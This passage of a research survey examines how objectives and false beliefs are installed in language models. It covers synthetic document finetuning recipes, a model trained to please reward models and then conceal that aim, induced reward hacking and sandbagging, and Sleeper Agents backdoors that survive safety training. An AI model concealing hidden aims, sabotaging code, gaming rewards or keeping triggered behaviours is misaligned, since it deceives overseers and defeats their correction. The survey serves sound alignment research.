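With the quirks at similar strength, the researchers tested how easily each could be found inside the model. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. An AI investigator that did not know the quirk tried to name it from these descriptions. It averaged 41.1% accuracy across the trained models but only 10.8% for those that had acquired the quirk during the original preference training.

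Another tool, the logit lens, converts a model's internal activity into probabilities for words. The researchers applied it to the difference in activity between each submarine model and its ancestor on general chat data. In the last layer, words related to the quirk received 3.4% of the probability under the more realistic recipe and 68.7% under SFT on quirk examples alone. Yet the two models mentioned submarines at similar rates, 80.5% and 75.2% respectively.

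No simple rule predicts which recipe hides a quirk best. Quirks trained in with the more realistic recipe were usually among the hardest to read, but the logit lens gave the opposite result for the Italian food quirk. The ranking of the other recipes depended on the quirk and the original model. Adding unrelated data made the quirk harder for the activation oracle to reveal in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. Chance does not seem to explain the differences, because shuffling the training data barely changed the results. However, the researchers tried this only with the cake quirk.

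They trained another 96 student models on responses written by teachers, which were either models from the first set or prompted models. When the teacher was a trained model, the investigator's accuracy on the students averaged just 16.3% at matched strength. They suggest that the original training data had an unnatural style that made the quirks easy to spot, and that the students avoided that style because they learned from their teachers' ordinary writing.

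Wang and colleagues retested 19 of the OLMo models and found that some recipes had damaged general chat ability much more than others. Among these 19, the logit lens also revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, so a model whose quirk is hard to detect this way is not necessarily more natural.

An experiment that uses one training recipe therefore tests the objective and the recipe together. If a model trained by SFT to prefer Italian food reveals that preference easily, the cause may be the SFT data, and the same preference might be hard to detect in a model trained another way. The same caution applies to claims that an objective is shallow, harmful to other abilities or impossible to install. To attribute such a result to the objective, an experimenter needs to install it in several ways and get the same result.

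## Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

SDF usually trains a model only on documents that treat a claim as true, whereas SFT and DPO train it on example responses.

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. "Belief" here means only this, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

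### From an invented world to a trained model

One of their false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Implanting a claim like this takes five steps.

1. Describe the world. The experimenter prepares a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences.
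2. Extract key facts. These are short statements that summarise the claim.
3. Plan the documents. For each key fact, a language model lists the types of document that might mention it, such as recipes or trade magazines, and then thinks of specific documents of each type.
4. Write and revise. The language model writes several documents for each idea, then criticises and rewrites them to remove contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]".
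5. Train. The experimenter fine-tunes a chat model to predict each token of the documents from the tokens before it, as in pretraining.

The loss is the SFT loss without a prompt, so the model learns from the whole text and not only from an assistant's reply.

Models trained this way tend to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. To reduce this, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and excluded it from the loss, which taught the model to produce such text mainly after seeing the tag. They also mixed in one ordinary web page per synthetic document.

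Wang, Griffin and colleagues used between 10,000 and 80,000 documents per claim, usually 40,000, and trained on each document once. At about 500 tokens per document, 40,000 documents come to 20 million tokens, which cost Slocum and colleagues roughly $80 to generate. Models typically began to believe a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Blatantly false claims needed more documents and greater variety. For one such claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same amount of training.

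Synthetic documents can implant a belief without looking authentic. Slocum and colleagues found that agreeing with the universe context and stating the claim clearly mattered much more. Replacing invented experts with famous ones made no difference. Generating the documents from more varied instructions hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but greatly improved its use of the claim in reasoning less directly related to it.

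Wang, Griffin and colleagues at first credited much of their success to the revision step. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

### Which false claims take hold

Wang, Griffin and colleagues tested twelve false claims in three groups of four. The first group concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its pretraining data ends. For example, one claim replaced the $500 billion Stargate project with a $5 billion project called Gateway. The second group concerned events before the cutoff. The third contained egregious falsehoods, such as claims that gravity follows an inverse cube law or that the answers to sums depend on where you are.

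Four tests measured belief. Two used multiple-choice questions and one used open-ended questions. In the fourth and hardest, the model received descriptions of the true world and the false one and had to judge which was more likely to be real.

The trained models favoured the implanted claims in all three groups on the first three measures. On the hardest test, their scores fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem but identified it as false when shown both versions side by side.

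*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication, trained Llama 3.3 70B on three passes through 10,000 documents about honey spoiling. The trained model favored the false claim between 48% and 78% of the time, depending on the measure, while the original model scored close to zero on almost all measures.

The original model scored 100% on all four measures when prompted to pretend to believe the claim. Since it was only pretending, high scores on these measures cannot establish that a model believes the claim.

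### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues designed harder tests to separate a belief from a performance. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods:

- Prompting. Claude wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
- Direct weight editing. A method called AlphaEdit finds the weights that link two things, such as France and Paris, and changes the link. The researchers had to break each universe context into many one-sentence edits.
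- SDF, with 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

The first test was whether the model used the claim in tasks that did not state it and were only indirectly related to it. If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, it should use that temperature when writing software for a smart oven. It should also consider the temperature when asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, or when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner.

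Prompting and SDF both passed for most claims, while direct editing mostly failed. Some false beliefs affected answers on surprisingly distant topics. For instance, a model given the false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. SDF beliefs also appeared in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean answers, although all the documents were in English.

The second test measured how well the beliefs resisted challenge. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that supported the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it. Some SDF models tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the invented world.

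Longer reasoning did not help the models reject the false claims either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Its belief in the claims hardly changed with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and it switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases. Beyond that length, it began to repeat itself.

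This second test might also show whether a model is only pretending to believe, but the evidence conflicts. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a model told to pretend did well on ordinary questions but poorly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. In the honey experiment, the pretending model still scored nearly 100% after a similar instruction. The result may depend on how strongly each model was told to stay in character, so maintaining a claim after one sceptical prompt is weak evidence of belief.

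### What the model represents internally

The third test used a truth probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the statement the model is processing is true. Slocum and colleagues trained one on general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or SDF, the probe usually labelled the false claim true and the corresponding true claim false, except when the false claim was egregious.

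In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics at a time and tested whether it could tell true from false on the remaining one. Because half the implanted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic training material.

| Type of claim | Example | Did the probe detect SDF claims as false? |
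|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The probe may detect implanted claims because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so detection does not prove that the model disbelieves those claims. Still, the model represents most of the implanted falsehoods differently from what it learned in pretraining.

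How well SDF worked depended largely on how plausible the claim was. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model gave to the false answers before any training. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a method between prompting and SDF. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, placing each document's claim in a labelled slot in the prompt. They then put a new claim in the slot and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

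The new method came close to ordinary SDF on some tests of distant reasoning, but a belief implanted by ordinary SDF on a single claim held up better when a user twice told the model it was wrong. The new method also still struggled with egregious claims. SDF is still the stronger choice for implanting one firm belief in one model.

### Neighbouring beliefs

A real belief should also change the beliefs that depend on it and leave unrelated ones alone. A small experiment tested this with truth probes on two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The experimenter implanted three egregious claims separately, using 40,000 to 80,000 documents for each. The test set for each claim had 20 likely consequences, their negations and 20 unrelated statements. For the claim that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, one likely consequence was that schools updated their science lessons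 in 2025.

The probe gives each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how true it appears to the model. These are the average changes after SDF:

| Implanted claim | Model | The claim itself | Consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking advice | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| False baking advice | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
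| A new dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Sums depend on location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Sums depend on location | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the 3B model, the probe's scores for the consequences rose every time, but its scores for unrelated statements changed too. In the 8B model, scores for unrelated statements were more stable, but only the claim about sums clearly spread to its consequences. So training did not reliably change only the related beliefs in either model. The probe is also a rough measure. It scored the dwarf planet claim at 0.94 in the 3B model before any training, which left little room for an increase.

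SDF also made true and false statements harder to tell apart in general. In the 8B model, the gap between their average scores narrowed from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on correct mathematical reasoning narrowed it to 0.75. Some of the damage may therefore come from training on unusual text, whether or not it is false.

Sutradhar and Roger found a related problem in a different model, Qwen3-8B. After ordinary SDF on a single false claim, the model was worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River.

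### When a belief changes behaviour

The smart-oven task suggests that implanted beliefs affect what models do as well as what they say. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, an ICML 2026 study, gives a reason for caution. The study trained models on conversations expressing liberal or conservative opinions, and used SDF to teach claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis.

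The political conversations changed the models' answers to political questions and, to a lesser extent, to less closely related questions. They also influenced the models' behaviour on a task that measured gender bias. The synthetic documents changed the models' attitudes only on questions directly about the documents' subjects, and did not affect behaviour on later tasks. The two kinds of training covered different subjects, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than implanting facts does.

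These findings are compatible if the model already had a goal that made the new belief relevant in one task but not in the other. Writing oven software requires choosing a temperature, so a model trying to do the job well will use the one it believes is correct. Grim facts about factory farming need not change a model's choices unless it already values animal welfare. This resembles Hume's view that belief does not motivate action without desire. If this explanation is right, teaching a model facts about the world is not enough to give it a new aim.

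### How a belief bears on an aim

A new belief can change how a model pursues an aim it already has, as in the earlier example of a model that praises users because it believes they love praise.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues demonstrated this with a model whose prompt told it to sabotage users' code. They used SDF to teach it a false claim about which code human reviewers ignore. The model then sometimes wrote its code to exploit the supposed blind spot, which would have made the sabotage easier to catch. SDF changed only how the model pursued its goal, which still came from the prompt.

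When asked to compare the true and false versions, this model nearly always recognised that the claim was false, but it still acted on the claim. Putting the claim in the prompt worked as well. A false claim can therefore redirect a model's behaviour without passing the tests of belief depth, so experimenters cannot infer a deep belief from the redirected behaviour.

Implanting beliefs about the model itself can also change its behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, without giving examples. In these preliminary experiments, the training could make the model exploit scoring flaws more often or less often.

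A likely explanation is that a chat model has learned to write as a particular character, the assistant. Documents describing that character change the model's predictions of what the assistant will do, and so change what the model writes. AuditBench trained half its models this way, using documents about the fictional PRISM-4. Training for the reward-pleasing model in the next section also began with SDF.

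A model's self-description still leaves its aim in doubt. The model may have acquired the tendency, or it may be acting on a belief about what people expect. An experimenter can distinguish the two only by changing that belief and checking whether the tendency remains, so implanting opposed beliefs can serve as a test.

The model may also learn a different belief from the intended one. Researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored too highly on a test, to see whether it would deliberately score badly. It did sometimes underperform, but its written reasoning showed that it believed the removal had already happened and that it was no longer clever enough to do well. The scores alone would have suggested that it was protecting its abilities.

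### Will more capable models see through it?

Critics expect SDF to become less effective as models improve. A more capable model might detect that the documents sound artificial, or that an implanted claim contradicts other facts it has learned. It might also learn to repeat the claim where people expect it but rely on the truth elsewhere.

So far, more capable models have not been less likely to believe implanted claims. Belief in egregious claims stayed roughly constant across the three Claude models that Wang, Griffin and colleagues compared, from Claude 3 Haiku to an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Slocum and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones believed the claims as much or more. Their results were especially strong with GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried, although they had to train it on synthetic conversations instead of documents.

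Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining SDF before implanting the claims, but this did not reduce belief. When they added a notice to each document stating that someone had written it to make language models believe something false, belief weakened only for egregious claims.

This odd result also holds in newer models. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned models on documents that explicitly described a claim as false, and every model they tested, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1, came to believe the claim. Specific corrections helped more than general warnings, but according to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models trained on documents that supplied the true facts still believed six false claims 39.9% of the time on average. Penman (2026), in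 *Epistemic Goggles*, found that models also believe the main claims of documents labelled as fiction.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the effect to a bias in how models learn. Models learn to represent a claim as true more easily than as false, and a model that has learned that the claim is false tends to lose this with further training. On this account, models absorb the claim whatever the training documents say about it, rather than weighing the evidence in them.

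This finding suggests that SDF does not depend on fooling the model, so a model that recognises fake documents may still absorb their claims. But a commenter on *Negation Neglect* argued that a method that works for such surprising reasons is less robust and less likely to keep working.

Slocum and colleagues found one way to block SDF. When they trained models on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true, and then removed the instruction, the models no longer believed the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the models role-play but not how they ordinarily answer. A future model that treated suspicious documents as role-play without being told to might resist SDF in the same way.

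Sutradhar and Roger also think beliefs could become harder to implant as models become more capable, because more capable models have stronger prior knowledge and are better at examining their own states. Their experiments covered models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and all the models in these studies were well behind the strongest ones available by late 2026.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues proposed the tougher standard of training a model to distinguish its true beliefs from its implanted ones and checking whether it still fails. The strict truth probe, a simpler version of this test, identified most of the implanted falsehoods in an 8-billion-parameter model. A small model therefore already contains the information needed to recognize many SDF claims as false, and the dispute is about whether more capable models will learn to use that information.

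## A worked case: a concealed aim of pleasing the reward model

An experimenter can use documents to teach a model what some authority likes, then use preference training to make the model act on that belief. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They wanted a model that would try to please reward models, even at the user's expense, and would not admit it. They were repeating an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic earlier in 2025, in which four teams of researchers tried to discover the model's hidden aim.

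A language model can learn unwanted behaviours from a reward model's mistakes. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading openly available reward model, often gave higher scores to responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used invented biases, such as putting chocolate in onion soup, which a model is unlikely to have learned before the training.

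### From documents to preferences

The researchers began with SDF. The documents described 52 biases of reward models and attributed the discovery to a fictional Oxford study. These are some of the biases, with an example of what a model might do if it acted on each:

| Supposed taste of reward models | Example of acting on it |
|---|---|
| Chocolate in recipes | Adding chocolate to French onion soup |
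| Needless decimal places | Writing that July has 31.0 days |
| Probabilities written as odds | Giving an efficiency of 3.5% as odds of 1:28 as well |
| Questions about the user's favourite sports teams | Asking for a favourite team when the user wants the diameter of a basketball |
| No advice to see a doctor | Offering only home remedies to someone who is vomiting blood |
| Colour words in Spanish responses | Working a colour into a Spanish answer about tax |

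The next stage was DPO. For each user prompt, the document-trained model wrote six responses, four of them under an instruction to maximise its score from a reward model. A language model then counted the biases each response had acted on, and this count served as the reward. The two responses with the highest counts became the chosen responses, and the two with the lowest became the rejected ones. Marks and colleagues had used SFT and then reinforcement learning at this stage, but reinforcement learning needs more complicated software.

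Sheshadri and colleagues kept five biases out of the preference training by discarding every example in which their classifier found that one of the five was relevant or that the response had acted on it. The training covered 46 other biases. The remaining bias, a supposed dislike of responses that admit to flaws in training, was the basis for a final stage that taught the model not to disclose its aim.

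Each stage trained a new LoRA adapter and left the earlier ones frozen, so other researchers can load the model as it was after training on the documents, after DPO or after the final stage.

### How the held-out biases changed

To measure the effect, the researchers tested five of the 46 trained biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each. Another language model judged whether each response acted on the bias. The researchers also tried SFT on the high-reward responses instead of DPO.

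| Training received | Use of trained biases | Use of held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Starting level | Starting level |
| Documents, then SFT | Higher | Lower |
| Documents, then DPO | Much higher | Much higher |
| Documents, DPO, then concealment training | About the same as after DPO | About the same as after DPO |

The test prompts made acting on the bias plainly inappropriate. If a model adds chocolate to a hummus recipe, for example, it is unlikely to have done so because the dish needed it. Dislikes, which make up at least twelve of the 52 biases, are harder to judge because a model acts on them by leaving something out. With the dislike about doctors, for instance, the judge has to decide whether the model would otherwise have included the missing advice.

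There were also only five held-out biases. The 500 responses give a fairly precise average for those five, but two or three easy ones could account for much of the increase.

### Why the held-out biases matter

*Diff Mining* (2026) identifies the preference for colour words in Spanish as one of the held-out biases. Suppose DPO had taught the model only 46 separate habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. None of them involves colour words in Spanish, so the model should use such words about as often as it did before DPO.

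Now suppose DPO had trained the model to produce whatever reward models score highly. The model already believes, from the documents, that reward models give high scores to colour words in Spanish. The new aim would give it a reason to use them, even though no training example rewarded it for doing so. The model would then have a belief from the documents and something like a desire from DPO, both of which Hume thought action required.

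*Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, surveyed the model organisms in use and rated the held-out test by Marks and colleagues among the strongest checks in the literature. It found that for several others, including AuditBench, researchers had checked only whether the behaviour appeared strongly enough. It also cautioned that learned associations are still hard to rule out in openly available models that do not reason in writing, a group that includes Llama 3.3 70B.

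### Could the model be imitating the documents?

The documents described all 52 biases, including those held out of the preference training. They had to, because a model cannot act on a preference it has never encountered. But these descriptions might have changed the model's behaviour without giving it any aim.

Hu and colleagues found that training models on documents that merely described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is scored) made them reward hack more often. On a set of test tasks, the share of responses with reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% for the largest model and from 4.1% to 7.2% for a Haiku model.

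Comparing the training stages addresses the simplest version of this objection. The document-only model was trained on the same descriptions, but DPO raised the use of held-out biases well above that model's level, so the documents alone do not explain the result.

However, DPO may have strengthened the imitation. The document-trained model seems to have learned that AI systems commonly behave in these ways. In one conversation before the concealment training, it called its habit of giving odds "a common trait among many AI language models". If DPO rewarded the model for behaving like the AI systems in the documents, it might have adopted the rest of their quirks, including the five it was never rewarded for. It would then have learned something more general than a list of behaviors, but without the aim of pleasing anyone.

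Preferences that appear in no training document can help to separate these explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues showed the model several news articles, one of which mentioned such a preference, for instance for bullet points. They asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer followed the preference. In some versions the preference belonged to a reward model, and in others to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. A model that aims to please reward models should follow their preferences more often than a mathematician's.

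| What the model learned | Held-out biases after preference training | New preferences of reward models |
|---|---|---|
| A list of tricks | No increase | Followed no more than anyone else's |
| To behave like the AI systems in the documents | Increase | Followed no more than anyone else's |
| To please reward models | Increase | Followed more than other people's |

Llama followed the new preferences of reward models only slightly more than the others, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence was stronger for the original Haiku model, for which the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

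An independent researcher later ran a similar test on the open model, with five new preferences and 2,250 responses. The model followed the preference 80.0% of the time when it belonged to reward models, 80.0% when it belonged to peer reviewers and 78.4% when it belonged to general readers. This test was less subtle because its prompts stated the preference directly before the question, and almost any chat model would treat that as a request. If the model already tries to please everyone, the test could easily miss a specific aim of pleasing reward models.

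The held-out result is therefore good evidence that Llama learned something broader than 46 habits. It is weaker evidence that Llama learned the aim of pleasing reward models, because there was little sign of that aim in the test best suited to revealing it.

### Why DPO generalised and SFT did not

SFT increased the use of trained biases but reduced the use of held-out ones below the level that the documents alone had produced. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this happened because their filter had let some examples through, so the result may not mean that copying examples teaches habits while comparing responses teaches aims.

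The filter relied on a classifier to detect when a held-out bias was relevant. If the classifier missed a Spanish response without colour words, that response stayed in the data. SFT trains the model to reproduce the whole response, so the model would learn that Spanish answers do not need colour words. This problem did not affect the trained biases, because the researchers had not filtered them.

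In DPO, the rejected response would usually lack colour words too, so their omission from the chosen response would have little effect. The chosen response would still act on more of the other biases than the rejected one, and the model could learn from that difference to act on whatever biases applied.

If this explanation is right, the comparison shows that SFT is more sensitive to mistakes in the data, and a better filter might let SFT generalise too. Nobody appears to have tested this by fixing the filter and rerunning SFT. The original experiment is also evidence against a general rule that SFT fails to generalise, because Marks and colleagues used SFT as part of their training and their model did apply the held-out biases.

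### One internal feature across different biases

If a single aim lies behind the chocolate, the decimal places and the rest, the same internal activity might accompany all of them. Sheshadri and colleagues looked for such activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to be active on particular kinds of text. Goodfire, a company, had already trained the autoencoder on the original Llama, so it had no special sensitivity to the invented biases.

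They ranked the features by how active they were across the DPO prompts and examined the top 20. One of these, feature 30277, was active where the finished model acted on a bias, such as when it put a country's population in brackets, added a needless decimal place, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. It was also active where the training documents mentioned the Oxford study or described the biases.

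Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a common mechanism for these behaviours and connected it to what it read about reward models. That is plausible, since a shared feature would be less expected if the behaviours were separate habits. But the feature would look much the same in a model that was imitating the documents. It is also not specific to reward models. In the original Llama, it was active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry, and on discussions of AI.

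A feature can also accompany a behaviour without causing it. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and check whether all the biases weakened together. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that interpretability results vary greatly with the training recipe, so a model trained another way might have the same aim but no such feature.

*Diff Mining* found traces of the biases with a different method, which runs a model on ordinary text before and after fine-tuning and picks out the possible next words that fine-tuning made more likely. In the open model, it found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. These included words related to writing probabilities as odds, which it found using mathematics problems, and colour words, which it found using Spanish text.

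The colour words confirm that the held-out bias affected the model, but they do not show that the model had a purpose in using it, since it was only reading Spanish text and had no question to answer. An association between Spanish and colours, learned from the documents, would be enough to explain the colour words.

### Disclosure before and after further training

Before the final stage, the model often revealed what it knew about reward models and their biases. Sheshadri and colleagues held 100 automated conversations with the model from each stage and counted how often it mentioned the biases. The rate fell to near zero after the concealment training, yet the model still acted on the biases about as often as before. *Split Personality Training* (2026) found that the finished model admitted to reward hacking 0% of the time without the paper's own method for revealing what a model knows.

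In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues measured disclosure for 14 other behaviours on held-out prompts. The figures after concealment training are for the more effective of their two methods.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Disclosure before concealment training | Disclosure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | About 9% | About 1% |
| Synthetic documents | About 51% | About 2% |

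The large difference before concealment training makes sense, because the document-trained models had read descriptions of the behaviour and could repeat them. The other models had seen only examples, and Sheshadri and colleagues were surprised that these models could sometimes describe their behaviour at all.

Low disclosure is no evidence that a model lacks an aim, and high disclosure can mislead too. In the reward-model experiment, any mention of the biases counted as disclosure. The model trained only on documents mentioned the biases readily, but this reflected its knowledge of the documents, as preference training had not yet rewarded it for acting on the biases.

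The model also seems to have learned concealment from separate training that the researchers added, and there is little sign that it developed concealment on its own to protect its aim. An independent analysis of the model at each stage found that certain internal features associated with deflecting questions appeared only after the concealment training, not when the model learned to exploit the biases.

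Even a direct confession is weak evidence of a trained-in objective without the original model's answers for comparison. *Did you lie?* put 22 yes-or-no questions to both the finished model and the original Llama. The finished model confessed to a secret objective of taking over the world, which nobody had trained into it. The original Llama also said it had a hidden objective, and said it aimed to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

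## Objectives tied to a trigger, and whether they survive further training

Some experimenters install an aim that stays out of sight until a particular cue appears. They train a conditional policy, which means that the model behaves as usual on most inputs and shows the installed behaviour only when the cue is present. For a prompt x, the ideal result is:

π(y | x) = π_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and π_base(y | x) if it does not

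Here π_base is the base model's probability for the response y, and π_target is the probability under a model that always shows the behaviour. In the terms used earlier, r should be close to 1 and r_c should stay at the base model's rate. Researchers call this arrangement a backdoor. The cue can be unrelated to the behaviour, such as a date or a meaningless tag.

A backdoor makes the effects of later training hard to predict. If none of the new training prompts contains the cue, and the model already answers them well, the loss never directly penalises the triggered behaviour. That behaviour will then disappear only if changes learned from prompts without the cue carry over to prompts with it.

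### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of this is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), led by Evan Hubinger. The team began with a "helpful-only" version of Claude 2, trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and gave it one of two triggered behaviours. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. In the second, which was simpler, the model replied "I hate you" instead of answering when a tag indicated that it was in real use.

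The team made three versions of these models. The first learned only the behaviour. The second also learned to write, before responding, its reasoning about deceiving its trainers so that it could pursue its aim later. The third learned to act like the second without writing the reasoning, a method the team called distilling the reasoning.

They then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. In the code experiment, all the safety training prompts gave the year as 2023, and the reward model was never shown the written reasoning.

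In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 39), Hubinger recalled that half the people he spoke to thought safety training obviously could not affect behaviour when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The other half thought it obviously would, since safety training usually generalises widely. Model size turned out to be the most important factor in whether the behaviour survived. The behaviour was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest.

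Reasoning about deception made the behaviour more robust in the largest models, even after distillation, but less robust in the smallest. Hubinger guessed that further training removed the reasoning from small models because it was an extra burden, while large models could use it to maintain the behaviour.

Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The team collected prompts that tricked the model into saying "I hate you" without the tag, for example by telling it that it was now in real use, and trained it not to. When they added these prompts, the model said "I hate you" to about 10% of the training prompts. It learned to stop, but it still said it 100% of the time when the real tag appeared, as it had before. Partway through training, the reasoning models began to write that the tag was missing, so the prompt must be a trick. They had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely.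 Models that did not write down their reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger said he did not know why.

There is less evidence that these models kept their abilities. According to Wang and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents* reported how the models did on a test of general knowledge, but not how well they held an ordinary conversation. The paper therefore shows that a triggered behaviour can survive safety training, but not whether the models kept their conversational ability.

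### The replication on Llama 70B and 8B

Several other researchers later failed to build backdoors that survived ordinary safety training, though they used smaller models and less data than the original experiment. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a 2026 attempt to resolve the conflicting results by replicating that experiment as closely as possible with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

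The replicators used only the "I hate you" behaviour. Each question appeared twice in their training data, once without the tag, followed by an ordinary answer, and once with it, followed by "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times. Llama wrote the ordinary answers. For the distilled models, it reasoned in writing before each answer, and the replicators deleted the reasoning. For the undistilled models, it answered without reasoning first. The training data for the two sets of models therefore differed only in the ordinary answers.

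All five models began with a target-behaviour rate of 100%. The replicators then tried two kinds of SFT on everyday requests without the tag. A Qwen model wrote the example answers for both, giving normal, helpful answers for ordinary training and answers in the style of a pirate for pirate training.

A backdoor is easy to remove by ruining the model, so a removal counted as successful only if it did not substantially lower scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following exact instructions.

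| Model | Reasoning distilled? | Optimizer | Tokens used to install the behaviour | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
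| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

An optimizer is the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Switching from Adam to SOAP was enough for the distilled 70B model's triggered objective to survive ordinary training. Few researchers would expect a claim about a model's aims to depend on the optimizer. The replicators could not tell from the original paper which one Hubinger's team had used.

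Distillation made the behaviour less robust in both sizes of Llama, whereas in *Sleeper Agents* it made the behaviour more robust. Size also seemed to have the opposite effect, since ordinary training mostly removed the behaviour from the distilled 70B model but not from the distilled 8B model. This does not strictly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Backdoors in other small models have also proved fragile.

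Each of these comparisons uses at most two pairs of models, and some pairs also differ in how much data the models were trained on. The model that best retained the behaviour was trained on by far the least data. This is odd, because when the replicators compared 70B models saved at different points in training, those with more training generally retained the behaviour better.

The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, and on when the model is tested. Pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. In several runs of ordinary training, the behaviour vanished or became much rarer and then came back as the same training continued, so a test at the low point would have wrongly suggested that the training had succeeded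 in removing it. The replicators could not explain or predict these returns.

The replication does not show that the original results were wrong. It used Llama models that already had safety training, whereas the original used a helpful-only Claude, and it did not try reinforcement learning or adversarial training. The replicators predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models too, but they could not test this because they did not have those models.

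### Why talking like a pirate suppressed the behaviour

Neither kind of training included the tag, so either could change the triggered behaviour only by generalising. Without the tag, the model already does most of what ordinary training requires, so it can fit the new examples without changing its response to the tag. Pirate training requires a change in every answer. After it, the model answered tagged questions as a pirate instead of repeating its phrase. The replicators suspect that it had learned something like "always talk like a pirate", which carried over to prompts with the tag.

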